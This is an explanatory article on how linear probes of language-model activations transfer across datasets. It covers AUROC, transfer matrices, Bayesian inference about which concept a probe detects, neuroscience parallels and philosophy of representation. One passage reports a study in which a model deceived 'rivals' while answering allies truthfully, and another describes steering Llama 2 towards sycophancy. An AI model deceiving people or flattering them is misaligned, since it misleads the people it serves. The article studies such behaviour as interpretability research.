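# Using probe transfer failures to find which concept a language model represents

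## Probes, steering vectors and transfer tests

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a language model's internal activations to detect a property of the text the model is processing, such as whether a statement is true, whether a review is favourable, or whether the model should refuse a request. Probes often score almost perfectly on new examples from their training dataset but do badly on negated sentences, text in another language, or a different prompt format. Researchers disagree about how much these failures reveal. Some use the pattern of failures to infer which property the probe learned, which may differ from the intended one. Others draw conclusions about the model itself, for instance that it has no single representation of truth.

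### From activations to a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has one vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token position. Each activation has 2,304 entries in Google's small Gemma-2-2b and 8,192 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Anyone training a probe has to choose which layer and position to read from.

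The position matters because these models process text from left to right, so an activation can depend only on its own token and earlier ones. In "The city of Chicago is in Canada", for example, no activation at "city" can reflect that the statement is false. To choose a position, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran Meta's LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt ending in that statement, replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". One group of influential activations was at the end of the statement, and Marks and Tegmark took their readings there, from the closing punctuation mark at layer 15. Other choices are common. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), for example, averages the activations over the tokens of a model's reply.

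Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network without changing the network. They compared the classifiers to thermometers placed at many points. Probing still uses a trained model, its activations at some layer, a dataset labelled for the property of interest, and a classifier that predicts the label from the activation.

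Marks and Tegmark, for example, built a labelled dataset of true and false statements about cities. Every statement follows the template "The city of [city] is in [country]", and each city appears once with its own country and once with a wrong one. They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country occurs in the true statements, so that the word "China" alone would not indicate whether a statement was true. They then ran the model on the statements, kept one activation for each, fitted a probe to 80% of the activations and tested it on the remaining 20%.

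The probe scores an activation x by taking its dot product with a learned vector w, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The vector w defines a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far along that direction the activation lies. The probe labels the statement "true" if the score is above a chosen threshold and "false" if it is below.

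Researchers mostly find w in one of three ways. The mean activation is μ₁ for the positive class (here, true statements) and μ₀ for the negative class.

- Difference in means: w = μ₁ − μ₀.
- Linear discriminant analysis: w = C⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where C is the covariance matrix of the activations around their own class means.
- Logistic regression: the w and b that minimise the sum of log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))) over the training examples, where y is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. The threshold on w·x is then −b.

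Difference in means, linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression can give different directions for the same data. If activations have only two entries, and the class means differ by 2 in the first and 1 in the second, the difference-in-means direction, which Marks and Tegmark call the mass-mean direction, is (2, 1). Suppose the entries vary independently within each class, with variance 1 in the first and 4 in the second. Linear discriminant analysis divides each difference by its variance and returns (2, 0.25), which gives the noisier second entry much less weight. Logistic regression tends towards the same direction as linear discriminant analysis, and Marks and Tegmark prove that the two coincide given unlimited data and two bell-shaped classes with equal covariance.

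Discounting noise helps on the data that supplied the covariance matrix, but other data may have different noise. Marks and Tegmark therefore applied the correction only when they tested a probe on its own dataset, and used the plain difference in means everywhere else. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) fitted all three kinds of linear probe to one set of labelled answers from Gemma-2-2b. On a second question-answering dataset, their AUROC scores (explained below) ranged from 0.62 to 0.70, depending on the kind of probe. A transfer failure is thus the failure of a particular direction, which depends on the fitting method as well as on the labels.

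A more flexible classifier could often predict the label better, but it may compute the property from other information in the activations. Its accuracy would then partly reflect what the classifier can compute. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments that check for this by training probes on randomised labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising. Linear probes tended to do much worse on those labels than on real ones, while non-linear probes tended to do only slightly worse.

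### The same direction as a steering vector

A direction that separates two classes of activation can also be used to change what a model does. While the model is running, the researcher replaces an activation x with x′ = x + αw, where w is the direction and α is a chosen number, and the later layers continue from x′. A direction used this way is called a steering vector.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built steering vectors from pairs of multiple-choice prompts. The prompts in each pair contained the same question, but one ended with the letter of the answer that showed a certain behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. They subtracted the activations at the answer letter and averaged the differences over many pairs to get a difference-in-means direction. They then added this vector at every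 token position after the user's prompt. In one example, the prompt suggested eating only dessert at every meal. Llama 2 7B called this "a great idea" when they added a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) at layer 13 with a multiplier of α = 2, and declined to recommend the diet when α was −2. Larger multipliers made the text worse, so they kept α within a modest range.

A direction that detects a concept well may still steer the model poorly. Marks and Tegmark trained a logistic-regression probe and a difference-in-means probe on city facts, and the two were about equally accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. When they added each probe's direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations for false vocabulary statements, the logistic-regression direction closed 13% of the gap between the model's verdicts on false and true statements, while the difference-in-means direction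 closed 77%. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods and ranked them differently for detection and steering. Difference in means was among the best at detecting concepts, but plain prompting beat every other method at steering.

Belinkov had pointed out that a probe shows a correlation between activations and a property, but leaves open whether the model relies on that property to produce its output. A case like the city facts raises three questions: what this probe reads, what the model encodes anywhere in its activations, and what the model uses. A single experiment rarely settles more than one of them.

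### AUROC, accuracy and the threshold

Most results in this field are reported as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Accuracy is the share of examples that fall on the correct side of the threshold. The following table gives invented scores from three probes for six statements, with each probe's threshold at 0.

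| Statement | Label | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | 3 | 9 | −3 |
| Tokyo is in Japan | true | 2 | 8 | −2 |
| Lima is in Peru | true | −1 | 7 | −1 |
| Cairo is in Chile | false | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Oslo is in Kenya | false | −2 | 5 | 2 |
| Delhi is in Spain | false | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.89 | 1 | 0 |
| **Accuracy** | | 67% | 50% | 0% |

Three true and three false statements make nine true-false pairs. Probe A scores the true statement higher in eight of them, all except Lima against Cairo, so its AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. The Lima and Cairo statements also fall on the wrong side of 0, so the probe classifies four of the six statements correctly.

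Probe B scores every true statement above every false one, so its AUROC is 1. But all six scores are above the threshold of 0, so it labels every statement "true" and its accuracy is 50%, the same as chance. The probe's direction is fine, and only the threshold needs to change. Any threshold between 6 and 7 would raise the accuracy to 100%.

A probe's threshold can easily stop working on new data even when the probe still ranks examples correctly. If a different prompt format shifts every activation by the same vector, every score shifts by the same amount, so the order stays the same but the old threshold no longer fits. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) fitted a direction and a threshold for detecting compliance in each of 20 domains and tested them on the other 19. Average AUROC fell only from 0.952 in the original domain to 0.943 in the others. Average accuracy also stayed fairly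 high, but in the worst cases accuracy fell to 0.556, which is close to guessing. Reporting only accuracy can therefore make a direction that transfers look like a failure, while reporting only AUROC can make a probe look ready for use when it is not.

Probe C ranks every pair in the wrong order, so its AUROC is 0. It is as informative as a probe with an AUROC of 1, because changing the sign of w would reverse every ranking. An AUROC of 0.5 indicates no information.

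### Reading a transfer matrix

A transfer test takes a probe made from one dataset, the source, and applies it unchanged to another, the target. It is a pure test of transfer only if choices such as the probe's layer are also made without target data. Bhandari and colleagues chose each probe's layer using source data alone and kept it for every target. *U-Space* (2026) fitted each method on 256 labelled responses from one benchmark and used another 256 from the same benchmark to choose the method's remaining settings before testing it on other data.

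Scores from several datasets form a transfer matrix, with one row for each source dataset and one column for each target dataset. The AUROCs in this matrix are invented.

| Source ↓ / Target → | City facts | Translations | Negated city facts | Chat answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City facts | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Translations | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Negated city facts | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
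| Chat answers | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.93 |

Published matrices differ in which axis holds the training data. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) puts it in the rows, as here, while Marks and Tegmark put it in the columns.

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows each probe's score on unseen examples from its own source. A high score means that some direction separates the labels within that dataset. It also gives a reference point for the other scores in the same column. For example, the city-facts probe scores 0.52 on chat answers, but a probe trained on chat answers scores 0.93, so the information was available in those activations and the city-facts direction did not capture it. If the probe trained on chat answers had scored only 0.55, we could conclude little about the city-facts probe from its failure, because no probe of that kind would have succeeded.

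The probe trained on city facts scores 0.94 on translations, an off-diagonal cell, so it transfers successfully. Whatever the probe detects correlates with truth in both datasets. The matrix need not be symmetric, because each cell tests one probe direction on one set of activations. A probe trained on chat answers scores 0.71 on city facts, while the city-facts probe scores 0.52 on chat answers.

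A cell near 0.5 means that the scores do not sort the target examples by label. The direction may be unrelated to the label there, or opposite results within the target set may cancel out. If half of the target statements were affirmative and half negated, a probe that ranked one half perfectly and the other half perfectly backwards would score 0.5 overall. A small target set can also produce a high score by chance. With the six statements above, randomly assigned labels would produce a perfect AUROC one time in 20. Bhandari and colleagues guard against this by shuffling the target labels 1,000 times and counting how often the shuffled labels score as well as the real ones.

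A cell near 0, like the 0.05 for city facts on negated city facts, is a reversal, meaning the probe consistently sorts the target data backwards. It must be detecting something that correlates positively with the label in the source data and negatively in the target data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports an extreme real case, in which a model answered allies truthfully and deceived rivals. A truth probe fitted on the ally trials, where the true answer was also the one the model was supposed to give, had an AUROC of 0.006 on the rival trials, where the two were opposites. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 on the rival trials when scored against the answer the model was supposed to give. Most real reversals are milder, such as the 0.28 that Ying and colleagues report for one of their probes.

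Suppose someone trains a truth probe on city facts and obtains the top row of the matrix. The labels "true" and "false" also matched other properties of the sentences almost as well. A true city statement pairs two names that often occur together, is something most people believe, and is usually probable text. In LLaMA-2-70B, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of a city statement and the log probability the model assigned to it. A probe that detected any of these properties could have scored close to 0.99 on the city data. What did this probe detect, given that it works on city facts and fails elsewhere?

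## The argument from a pattern of transfer to a concept

Researchers who infer what a probe detects from where it fails rely on an argument with four premises. This is the argument for the truth probe trained on city facts.

1. Several candidate concepts fit the source labels about equally well. For city facts, truth competes with word association, probable text and common belief.
2. The candidates disagree about some target data. Among negated statements, for instance, the true ones are no longer the ones that pair closely associated names.
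3. A probe that detects a concept in the source data detects the same concept in the target data. Its AUROC is therefore high where the concept still matches the label, near 0.5 where the two are unrelated, and well below 0.5 where they are opposites.
4. The probe's scores on the target data match the predictions of some candidates and contradict those of others.

The conclusion is that the probe probably detects one of the candidate concepts whose predictions were correct. The argument covers only the candidates that someone has listed, and its conclusion is about the probe, which is one direction among many in the model's activations.

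### Why truth has so many rivals

It is hard to build a truth dataset in which truth is the only property that fits the labels. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain why in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. The person training the probe must know which statements are true and be confident that the model knows too. This excludes "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", most of philosophy and nearly everything about the future. The remaining statements are uncontroversial facts, which are also easy to check online and accepted by scientists. A probe that detected "true and easy to check online" would fit the labels as well as one that detected truth, and adding more statements of the same kind would not distinguish the two.

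Removing the truth labels does not help either. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get consistent scores, roughly in the way that their probabilities should add up to one. Herrmann and Levinstein object that many properties are consistent in this way, such as "most Westerners believe this" and "this is true in a certain imaginary world."

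A careful designer can rule out rival explanations one at a time. Marks and Tegmark did this by matching the frequencies of right and wrong countries. Adding negated sentences is an easy way to rule out word association. Herrmann and Levinstein expect the other properties that coincide with truth to be harder to rule out.

### Predictions for four candidates

The candidate concepts also have to differ on the target data, which a researcher can check by measuring each one on that data. The model's log probabilities show which statements are probable text, and counts from a large body of text show which names occur together. Common belief is harder to measure because it requires a survey.

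Consider four target datasets, each illustrated by one true and one false statement:

- **Affirmed:** "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan".
- **Negated:** "The city of Paris is not in Japan" and "The city of Paris is not in France".
- **Oddly worded truths:** "In France it is that lies the city of Paris" and "The city of Paris is in Italy".
- **Surprising truths:** "Panama hats come from Ecuador" and "Panama hats come from Panama".

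The last two datasets both contain true sentences that are improbable, one because of their wording and the other because of their content. Suppose the researcher has measured the candidates and kept only pairs in which the model gives the true statement a lower probability than the false one. For the surprising truths, suppose also that word association and common belief favour the false statement in every pair kept. The table shows the results to expect from a probe that detects exactly one candidate, equally well on every dataset. "High" means an AUROC near 1, and "reversed" means one near 0.

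| The probe detects | Affirmed | Negated | Oddly worded truths | Surprising truths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | high | high | high | high |
| Commonly believed | high | high | high | reversed |
| Closely associated words | high | reversed | high | reversed |
| Probable text | high | reversed | reversed | reversed |

The negated column splits the candidates into two pairs. "The city of Paris is not in Japan" is true and "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but a probe for associated words ranks the false statement higher because Paris is more closely associated with France. A probe for probable text usually does the same, because "France" is still a likelier continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" than any particular wrong country. Probes for truth and common belief both rank the true statement higher, since people who think Paris is in France also think it is not in Japan.

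No single column separates all four candidates, but the four rows all differ, so the four datasets together could tell these candidates apart. They could not separate "true" from a fifth candidate, "true and easy to check online", because the two rows would be identical. Separating those two would require a dataset of truths that nobody can easily check, and the researcher would struggle to label it.

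A real probe may also detect a mixture of concepts, since the fitting procedure doesn't restrict it to one. Ying and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on one kind of truth can combine a direction that works for many kinds with one that works only for the kind it was trained on. A probe that responded equally to truth and to word association would rank affirmed statements very well, but on negated ones the two responses would cancel and its AUROC would be about 0.5. This pattern matches none of the rows above, although two of the four candidates would be partly right.

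### How far one reversal shifts the odds

Researchers can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strongly a result favours one candidate over another. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that the city-facts probe has an AUROC of 0.05 on negated city facts. Before the test, a researcher gives "true" a probability of 40% and each of the other three candidates 20%. The researcher also judges that a probe has an 80% chance of reversing if its candidate predicts a reversal, and a 2% chance if its candidate predicts a high score. To get the updated probabilities, the researcher multiplies each starting probability by the chance of a reversal under that candidate, then divides each product by the sum of all four (0.332).

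| The probe detects | Before | Chance of a reversal | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 40% | 0.02 | 0.008 | 2.4% |
| Commonly believed | 20% | 0.02 | 0.004 | 1.2% |
| Closely associated words | 20% | 0.80 | 0.160 | 48.2% |
| Probable text | 20% | 0.80 | 0.160 | 48.2% |

Truth began as the most probable hypothesis and is now nearly ruled out. Associated words and probable text are tied, because the reversal was equally likely under both. Testing more negated statements would not break the tie, but testing a dataset for which the two hypotheses predict different scores would. If the probe scored high on the oddly worded truths, and the same likelihoods of 80% and 2% applied, associated words would rise to 90.9% and probable text would fall to 2.3%.

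The result depends heavily on the 2% probability that a probe which detects truth in affirmed statements will reverse on negated ones. Choosing a probability that low assumes that the model encodes truth in the same direction for both. The model might instead encode truth in opposite directions for the two, in which case a probe could detect truth perfectly in the city data and still reverse on negated statements.

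Suppose the researcher splits the 40% for truth into 30% for "true, in a constant direction" and 10% for "true, in a direction that flips under negation". The flipping version predicts the reversal, so it gives the reversal a probability of 0.80. The updated probabilities are then 1.5% for the constant version, 19.5% for the flipping version, 1.0% for common belief, and 39.0% each for associated words and probable text. Truth now has 21% in total, compared with 2.4% without the split, although the evidence and the starting total are the same. Researchers who have observed real reversals on negated statements can therefore agree on the data and still disagree about what the reversals mean. Testing the probe on the surprising truths would help, because they are all affirmed. A probe for truth that flips only under negation should score high on them, while probes for associated words or probable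 text should reverse.

The 80% and 2% also hold only if the test is sound. For example, a change of prompt format between source and target could cause a failure that none of these candidates predicts.

### What neuroscientists learned from the same test

Neuroscientists, who train linear classifiers (usually called decoders) on recordings of brain activity, have long asked whether a concept keeps one direction across conditions. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) studied monkeys that saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. A correct response earned a reward for two of the images and only avoided a delay for the other two. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed at once, without any signal. The monkeys were therefore always in one of two hidden contexts, which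 combined with the four images to make eight conditions.

The usual way to test whether neurons carry the context is to train a decoder on some trials from all eight conditions and test it on others from the same conditions. This resembles a diagonal cell in a transfer matrix. Bernardi and colleagues also measured cross-condition generalization performance by training the decoder on some conditions and testing it on the rest. For example, a decoder might learn to tell the contexts apart on rewarded trials and then be tested on unrewarded ones. They call a variable "abstract" if its decoder passes this harder test. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, treat this kind of abstraction as closely related to the idea that language models encode concepts as consistent directions.

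A variable can pass the ordinary test but fail the harder one. For example, four conditions, one rewarded and one unrewarded from each context, might be points placed at random in a space with one dimension per neuron. With enough neurons, some plane separates the two points of one context from those of the other, so the context is decodable. But a plane fitted to only the two rewarded conditions doesn't predict where the unrewarded ones lie. Each is equally likely to fall on either side, so the decoder performs at chance.

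*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* describes a task in which a visual cue indicated which rule two monkeys should follow. Shortly after the cue appeared, a decoder could read the rule from the first monkey's neurons, but cross-condition generalization for the rule was at chance. At that moment, the shape of the cue was abstract in this monkey, while in the second monkey the rule was abstract and the shape was not. Later in the trial, the rule became abstract in the first monkey too. Anyone who had only the early transfer results would have wrongly concluded that the first monkey's neurons did not carry the rule. The same mistake is possible with a language model if a probe fails to transfer at one layer or token position.

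Successful transfer is also easy to overrate. Researchers in human brain imaging call the same procedure cross-decoding or cross-classification, and a review, *Multivariate cross-classification* (2015), presents it as a way to test for abstraction. Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023), in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, argue that above-chance transfer is evidence only that the code does not change completely between contexts. The code may still change a great deal, a little, or not at all.

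Soto and Narasiwodeyar demonstrated the problem on the primary visual cortex, where earlier research had shown that the code for a pattern's position depends on its orientation. They showed people striped patterns at several positions and orientations. A classifier trained to read position at one orientation also worked at others, which would ordinarily suggest, incorrectly, that the code for position tolerates changes in orientation. They therefore recommend also testing whether performance drops between the training context and the new one. They treat good transfer with no detectable drop as favouring a tolerant code, a drop with no transfer as favouring a context-specific one, and transfer with a drop as inconclusive. Many off-diagonal cells in transfer matrices show both transfer and a drop. For example, the invented chat-answers probe has an AUROC of 0.93 on its own data and 0.71 on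 city facts.

Part of their difficulty is specific to brain imaging, which measures the pooled activity of many neurons and can hide differences between them. *Testing the generalization of neural representations* draws a stronger conclusion for recordings of individual neurons, where successful cross-decoding makes it plausible that the brain itself reads the variable in a similar way. Language-model researchers have an advantage because they can read every entry of an activation exactly. But a probe reduces the activation to a single number, and two quite different patterns can give the same number.

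#### Asymmetric transfer

Transfer often works better in one direction than in the other, and neuroscientists have sometimes taken this as evidence about how two codes are related. In 2009, Evelyn Eger and colleagues found that a decoder for numerical size trained on digits worked on groups of dots, while one trained on dots did not work on digits. They saw this as support for a model where only some of the neurons that respond to the number of dots also respond to digits. A decoder trained on digits would then rely on the shared neurons, while one trained on dots would also rely on many that don't respond to digits.

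Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019) showed in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification* that a difference in noise alone can produce an asymmetry. They simulated two datasets from a brain region of 900 measurement points, of which 392 responded to the stimuli. Both datasets had the same underlying pattern, but one had more noise added. Decoders trained on the noisier data and tested on the cleaner data did better than decoders trained on the cleaner data and tested on the noisier data, by more than 10 percentage points when the difference in noise was large enough. A plausible reason is that averaging over many noisy examples still gives a roughly correct direction, which is enough to classify clean examples, whereas even a very accurate direction cannot reliably classify very noisy examples.

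Their simulations also produced an asymmetry when the informative points in one dataset were a subset of those in the other, even with equal noise. Eger's explanation could therefore be right, but the asymmetry alone does not establish it. *Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts* has the same problem. It tests a theory of consciousness on stimuli that people did or did not notice. The theory predicts that the brain activity on unseen trials also occurs on seen trials, along with additional activity, so a decoder should transfer better from unseen to seen trials than from seen to unseen. But the study also found that the brain codes seen stimuli more reliably, and a difference in reliability predicts the same asymmetry.

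The invented transfer matrix is also asymmetric, since the chat-answers probe did better on city facts than the city-facts probe did on chat answers. If chat answers are noisier than short templated statements, we should expect about the same result even when both probes detect the same thing, so the asymmetry alone doesn't show that the chat probe detects a more general kind of truth. A researcher can test whether noise explains the asymmetry by adding noise to the city activations until the two diagonal scores match, and then repeating both transfers.

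### What the probe reads, what the model encodes and what it uses

Discussions of transfer failures often run together three conclusions that need different evidence.

A row of the transfer matrix is most directly evidence about what the probe detects. If the evidence favours associated words, we can conclude that this direction sorts these datasets by word association. A different fitting method or layer might give a direction that sorts them by truth.

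A probe's failure to transfer does not show that the model fails to encode the concept. The diagonal of the invented matrix shows that truth could be read from the same activations on which the city-facts probe reversed. Some researchers have gone further and concluded from poor transfer between pairs of datasets that the model has no general truth direction, meaning one that works across domains. Ying and colleagues call this inference flawed. A general direction may exist even if training on a single domain does not find it, and they recovered one by training on several domains jointly.

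Claims that a model does encode a property can be too easy to establish. By the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, an activation h computed from a sentence s cannot contain more information about a property Z than the sentence does:

I(Z; h) ≤ I(Z; s)

Here I(Z; h) is the mutual information, or how much knowing h reduces uncertainty about Z. If different sentences always produce different activations, no information is lost and the two sides are equal. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) concludes that, under a very mild assumption, a language model's word vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. In that sense the model "encodes" the truth of a statement as fully as the printed words do, so saying that it encodes truth tells us almost nothing about the model.

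Requiring the probe to be linear makes the claim stronger, though perhaps not by much. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated two hidden quantities, transformed them with fixed random functions, and fed the result to a small, untrained network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear readout recovered both quantities almost perfectly. The readout also worked outside its training range if the network was wide enough. They propose transfer as one of three tests for a much stricter claim, that the quantities account for most of the variation in the activations and do so linearly. They argue that failing the tests rules this claim out, but passing doesn't prove it.

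"The model encodes truth" could mean that the information is present in some form, that a linear probe can extract it within one dataset, or that a single direction works across many datasets. If one probe fails to transfer, that is only weak evidence against a shared direction and no evidence against the other two claims.

A transfer matrix also does not show what the model uses. Its scores all come from activations recorded without intervening on the model, so the matrix would look the same even if later layers did not use the probe's direction at all. Changing the activations and observing the output gives more direct evidence. Ying and colleagues define truth directions only by what the directions encode, and test separately whether they affect the model's answers.

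### Is there a fact about which concept it is?

So far we have assumed that a direction stands for one concept, and that the difficulty is finding out which. Philosophers have long doubted that correlations can determine which concept a state stands for. Jerry Fodor called one version of this difficulty the disjunction problem. Suppose a mental state occurs when someone sees a horse, and also when they see a cow on a dark night. If a state means whatever reliably causes it, then this one means "horse or cow on a dark night", and the person is never mistaken. Yet we would like to say that the state means "horse" and that the person makes a mistake on dark nights.

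The city-facts probe raises the same problem. Suppose activations lie far along its direction for true affirmed statements and for false negated ones. The model may represent truth along that direction and get negated statements wrong, or it may represent word association and get every statement right. The transfer matrix is the same in both cases, because it records only which statements score high, not which ones should.

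Theories that base representation on information also have difficulty explaining how a representation can be false. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) places probing in a philosophical tradition in which a state represents something by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. For the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing were only carrying information in this sense, false representations would be impossible, so these theories need either an extra ingredient or a looser notion of information. The essay *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that mutual information cannot provide a standard for when a state is wrong. An outside interpreter could provide one, but then the error would not be the model's own. A model that predicts the next word well seems to be making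 no mistake by its own standard.

#### Harding's three conditions

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, avoids part of the problem by fixing a task first and judging errors by their effect on it. A set of activations represents a property if three conditions hold:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform the task.
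- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

A successful probe shows that the information condition holds. The information that the activation h carries about the label Z is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's expected cross-entropy is never less than H(Z | h). With evenly split true and false labels, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an expected cross-entropy of 0.1 bits shows that the activations contain at least 0.9 bits about the label.

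Harding would test whether a model uses information about a property by altering an activation and seeing whether the output gets worse. The change should reduce the information about the property that the later layers can decode, and leave everything else in the activation as it was. Nobody knows how the later layers decode the property, so Harding treats probes as stand-ins for them and requires the change to make every plausible, successful probe less certain. The plausible probes are the linear ones that are no larger than necessary. Leaving everything else unchanged is also difficult, because the same activations carry information about many properties. To choose "waves" over "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us", a model may need to represent both which nouns are singular and how the sentence fits together, and removing one kind of information could damage the other.

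Misrepresentation is meant to explain failures. For example, a model might wrongly judge "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because it represented "waltzes" as a verb. An activation is incorrect when it leads later layers to treat the input as having a property it lacks. *Representation in large language models* (2025) does not include misrepresentation as a separate condition, and also objects that a general account of representation should not depend on a chosen task. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the condition redundant for truth, because a model that represents truth values at all could assign the wrong one.

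Harding's conditions alone do not distinguish between the candidate concepts for the city-facts probe. If the task contains only affirmed city statements, and "true" and "commonly believed" give the same labels for all of them, then any probe that succeeds for one concept also succeeds for the other. The test for use would require the same change to the activations and give the same result for both. The only way to distinguish them is to widen the task until the labels differ, as a transfer test does. Specifying the task does help with Fodor's problem. If the task is to say whether statements are true, and the activation for "The city of Paris is not in France" leads the model to call it true, this counts as an error by the task's standard.

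#### Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein ask when it is useful to say that an internal state of a language model plays the role of belief. They propose four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

- **Accuracy:** the decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** they are logically consistent, agree across rewordings, and extend to compound statements such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
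- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on beliefs, to determine its output.

The city-facts probe in the invented matrix is highly accurate on its own subject. It fails badly on coherence because it gives similar scores to "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France". Its uniformity is good between cities and translations but poor between cities and chat answers. We don't know whether the model uses the direction.

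Of the four requirements, uniformity depends most on transfer and is the most open to dispute, but the practical case for it is strong. People want to read a model's beliefs on subjects where they do not know the answers. If the truth direction changed with every subject, they would need labelled answers in each new subject to find it. Uniformity also protects against finding beliefs where there are none. In a space with thousands of dimensions, some direction will separate almost any small set of statements into any two groups, so a decoder fitted separately to each set will almost always appear to succeed.

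Herrmann and Levinstein require one method to work on every subject, but many accounts of belief don't specify how a mind stores what it believes. They accept that a model could track truth with different mechanisms for different subjects and still have beliefs in some sense. Whether a model meets their requirement also depends on the available methods. They count a direction that flips between subjects as two decoding schemes, so a model with such a direction fails by the standard of a simple linear probe. If someone worked out a rule for when the direction flips, a decoder that followed the rule could work on every subject, and the same model would pass. They accept this consequence. In their view, the requirement stays fixed while the kinds of method that can meet it improve.

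That answer is reasonable for someone who wants a lie detector, because a detector has to work on unfamiliar subjects with the methods that exist. It is less convincing as a condition for a model to track truth, because meeting that condition should not depend on how good our probes are. A probe may be useless on a new subject even if the model represents the truth about that subject.

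## Why a probe transfers, fails or reverses

A probe for truth can reverse on a dataset even when the model encodes truth perfectly there. A toy model with two features shows how, and the same arithmetic explains several results about real probes.

### Truth and word association in two dimensions

Suppose that every statement has two properties. Truth, t, is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Association, a, is +1 if the statement pairs closely associated names and −1 if it does not. The activation has two entries:

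h = t·s_t·e₁ + a·s_a·e₂

Here e₁ = (1, 0) is the direction for truth, e₂ = (0, 1) is the direction for association, and the positive numbers s_t and s_a are the strengths of the two features. In the source data, which are affirmed city facts, truth and association always agree, so a = t. The mean activation is (s_t, s_a) for true statements and (−s_t, −s_a) for false ones, which makes the difference-in-means direction w = (2s_t, 2s_a). The probe's score for any statement is then

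w·h = 2(t·s_t² + a·s_a²)

The strengths are squared because a stronger feature both gets a larger weight in the probe and moves the activation further.

Suppose association is the stronger feature, with s_t = 1 and s_a = 2, so that the score is 2t + 8a. In the source data, true statements score 10 and false ones −10. In negated statements a = −t, so true statements score −6 and false ones 6. The probe therefore ranks every false negated statement above every true one, although the first entry of the activation still shows whether each statement is true.

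In a target dataset where association is independent of truth, true statements might score 10 or −6 and false ones 6 or −10, all equally often. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. But a threshold of 0 sorts the statements purely by association, so the accuracy is 50%. Changing the threshold would raise the accuracy to 75% at most, so this failure differs from a shift that preserves the ranking.

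A probe that detected only association would have an AUROC of 0.5 on these data. This one does better because it also scores true statements higher than false statements with the same association. That difference is small, so adding random noise with a standard deviation of 4 to the scores lowers the AUROC to 0.63.

Training on equal numbers of affirmed and negated statements removes the problem. Half of the true statements then have a = 1 and half have a = −1, and the same is true of the false statements, so association averages out of both class means. The difference-in-means direction becomes (2, 0), which is the truth direction. With three affirmed statements for every negated one, the direction is (2, 2), and the probe still reverses on negated statements.

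Finally, if the strengths are swapped, so that s_t = 2 and s_a = 1, a probe trained only on affirmed statements has the direction (4, 2) and scores statements as 8t + 2a. It ranks every target dataset perfectly, even though its direction is 27 degrees from the truth direction. Its association component would cause ranking errors only on data where association varied more than four times as strongly as in the source.

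| Probe | AUROC when a = t | AUROC when a is independent | AUROC when a = −t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association stronger, affirmed statements only | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Association stronger, balanced joint training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Truth stronger, affirmed statements only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A reversal therefore shows that something other than a constant truth direction contributed more to the score on the target data than that direction did. The probe may still respond partly to truth, and even a probe that transfers perfectly may respond to other features too.

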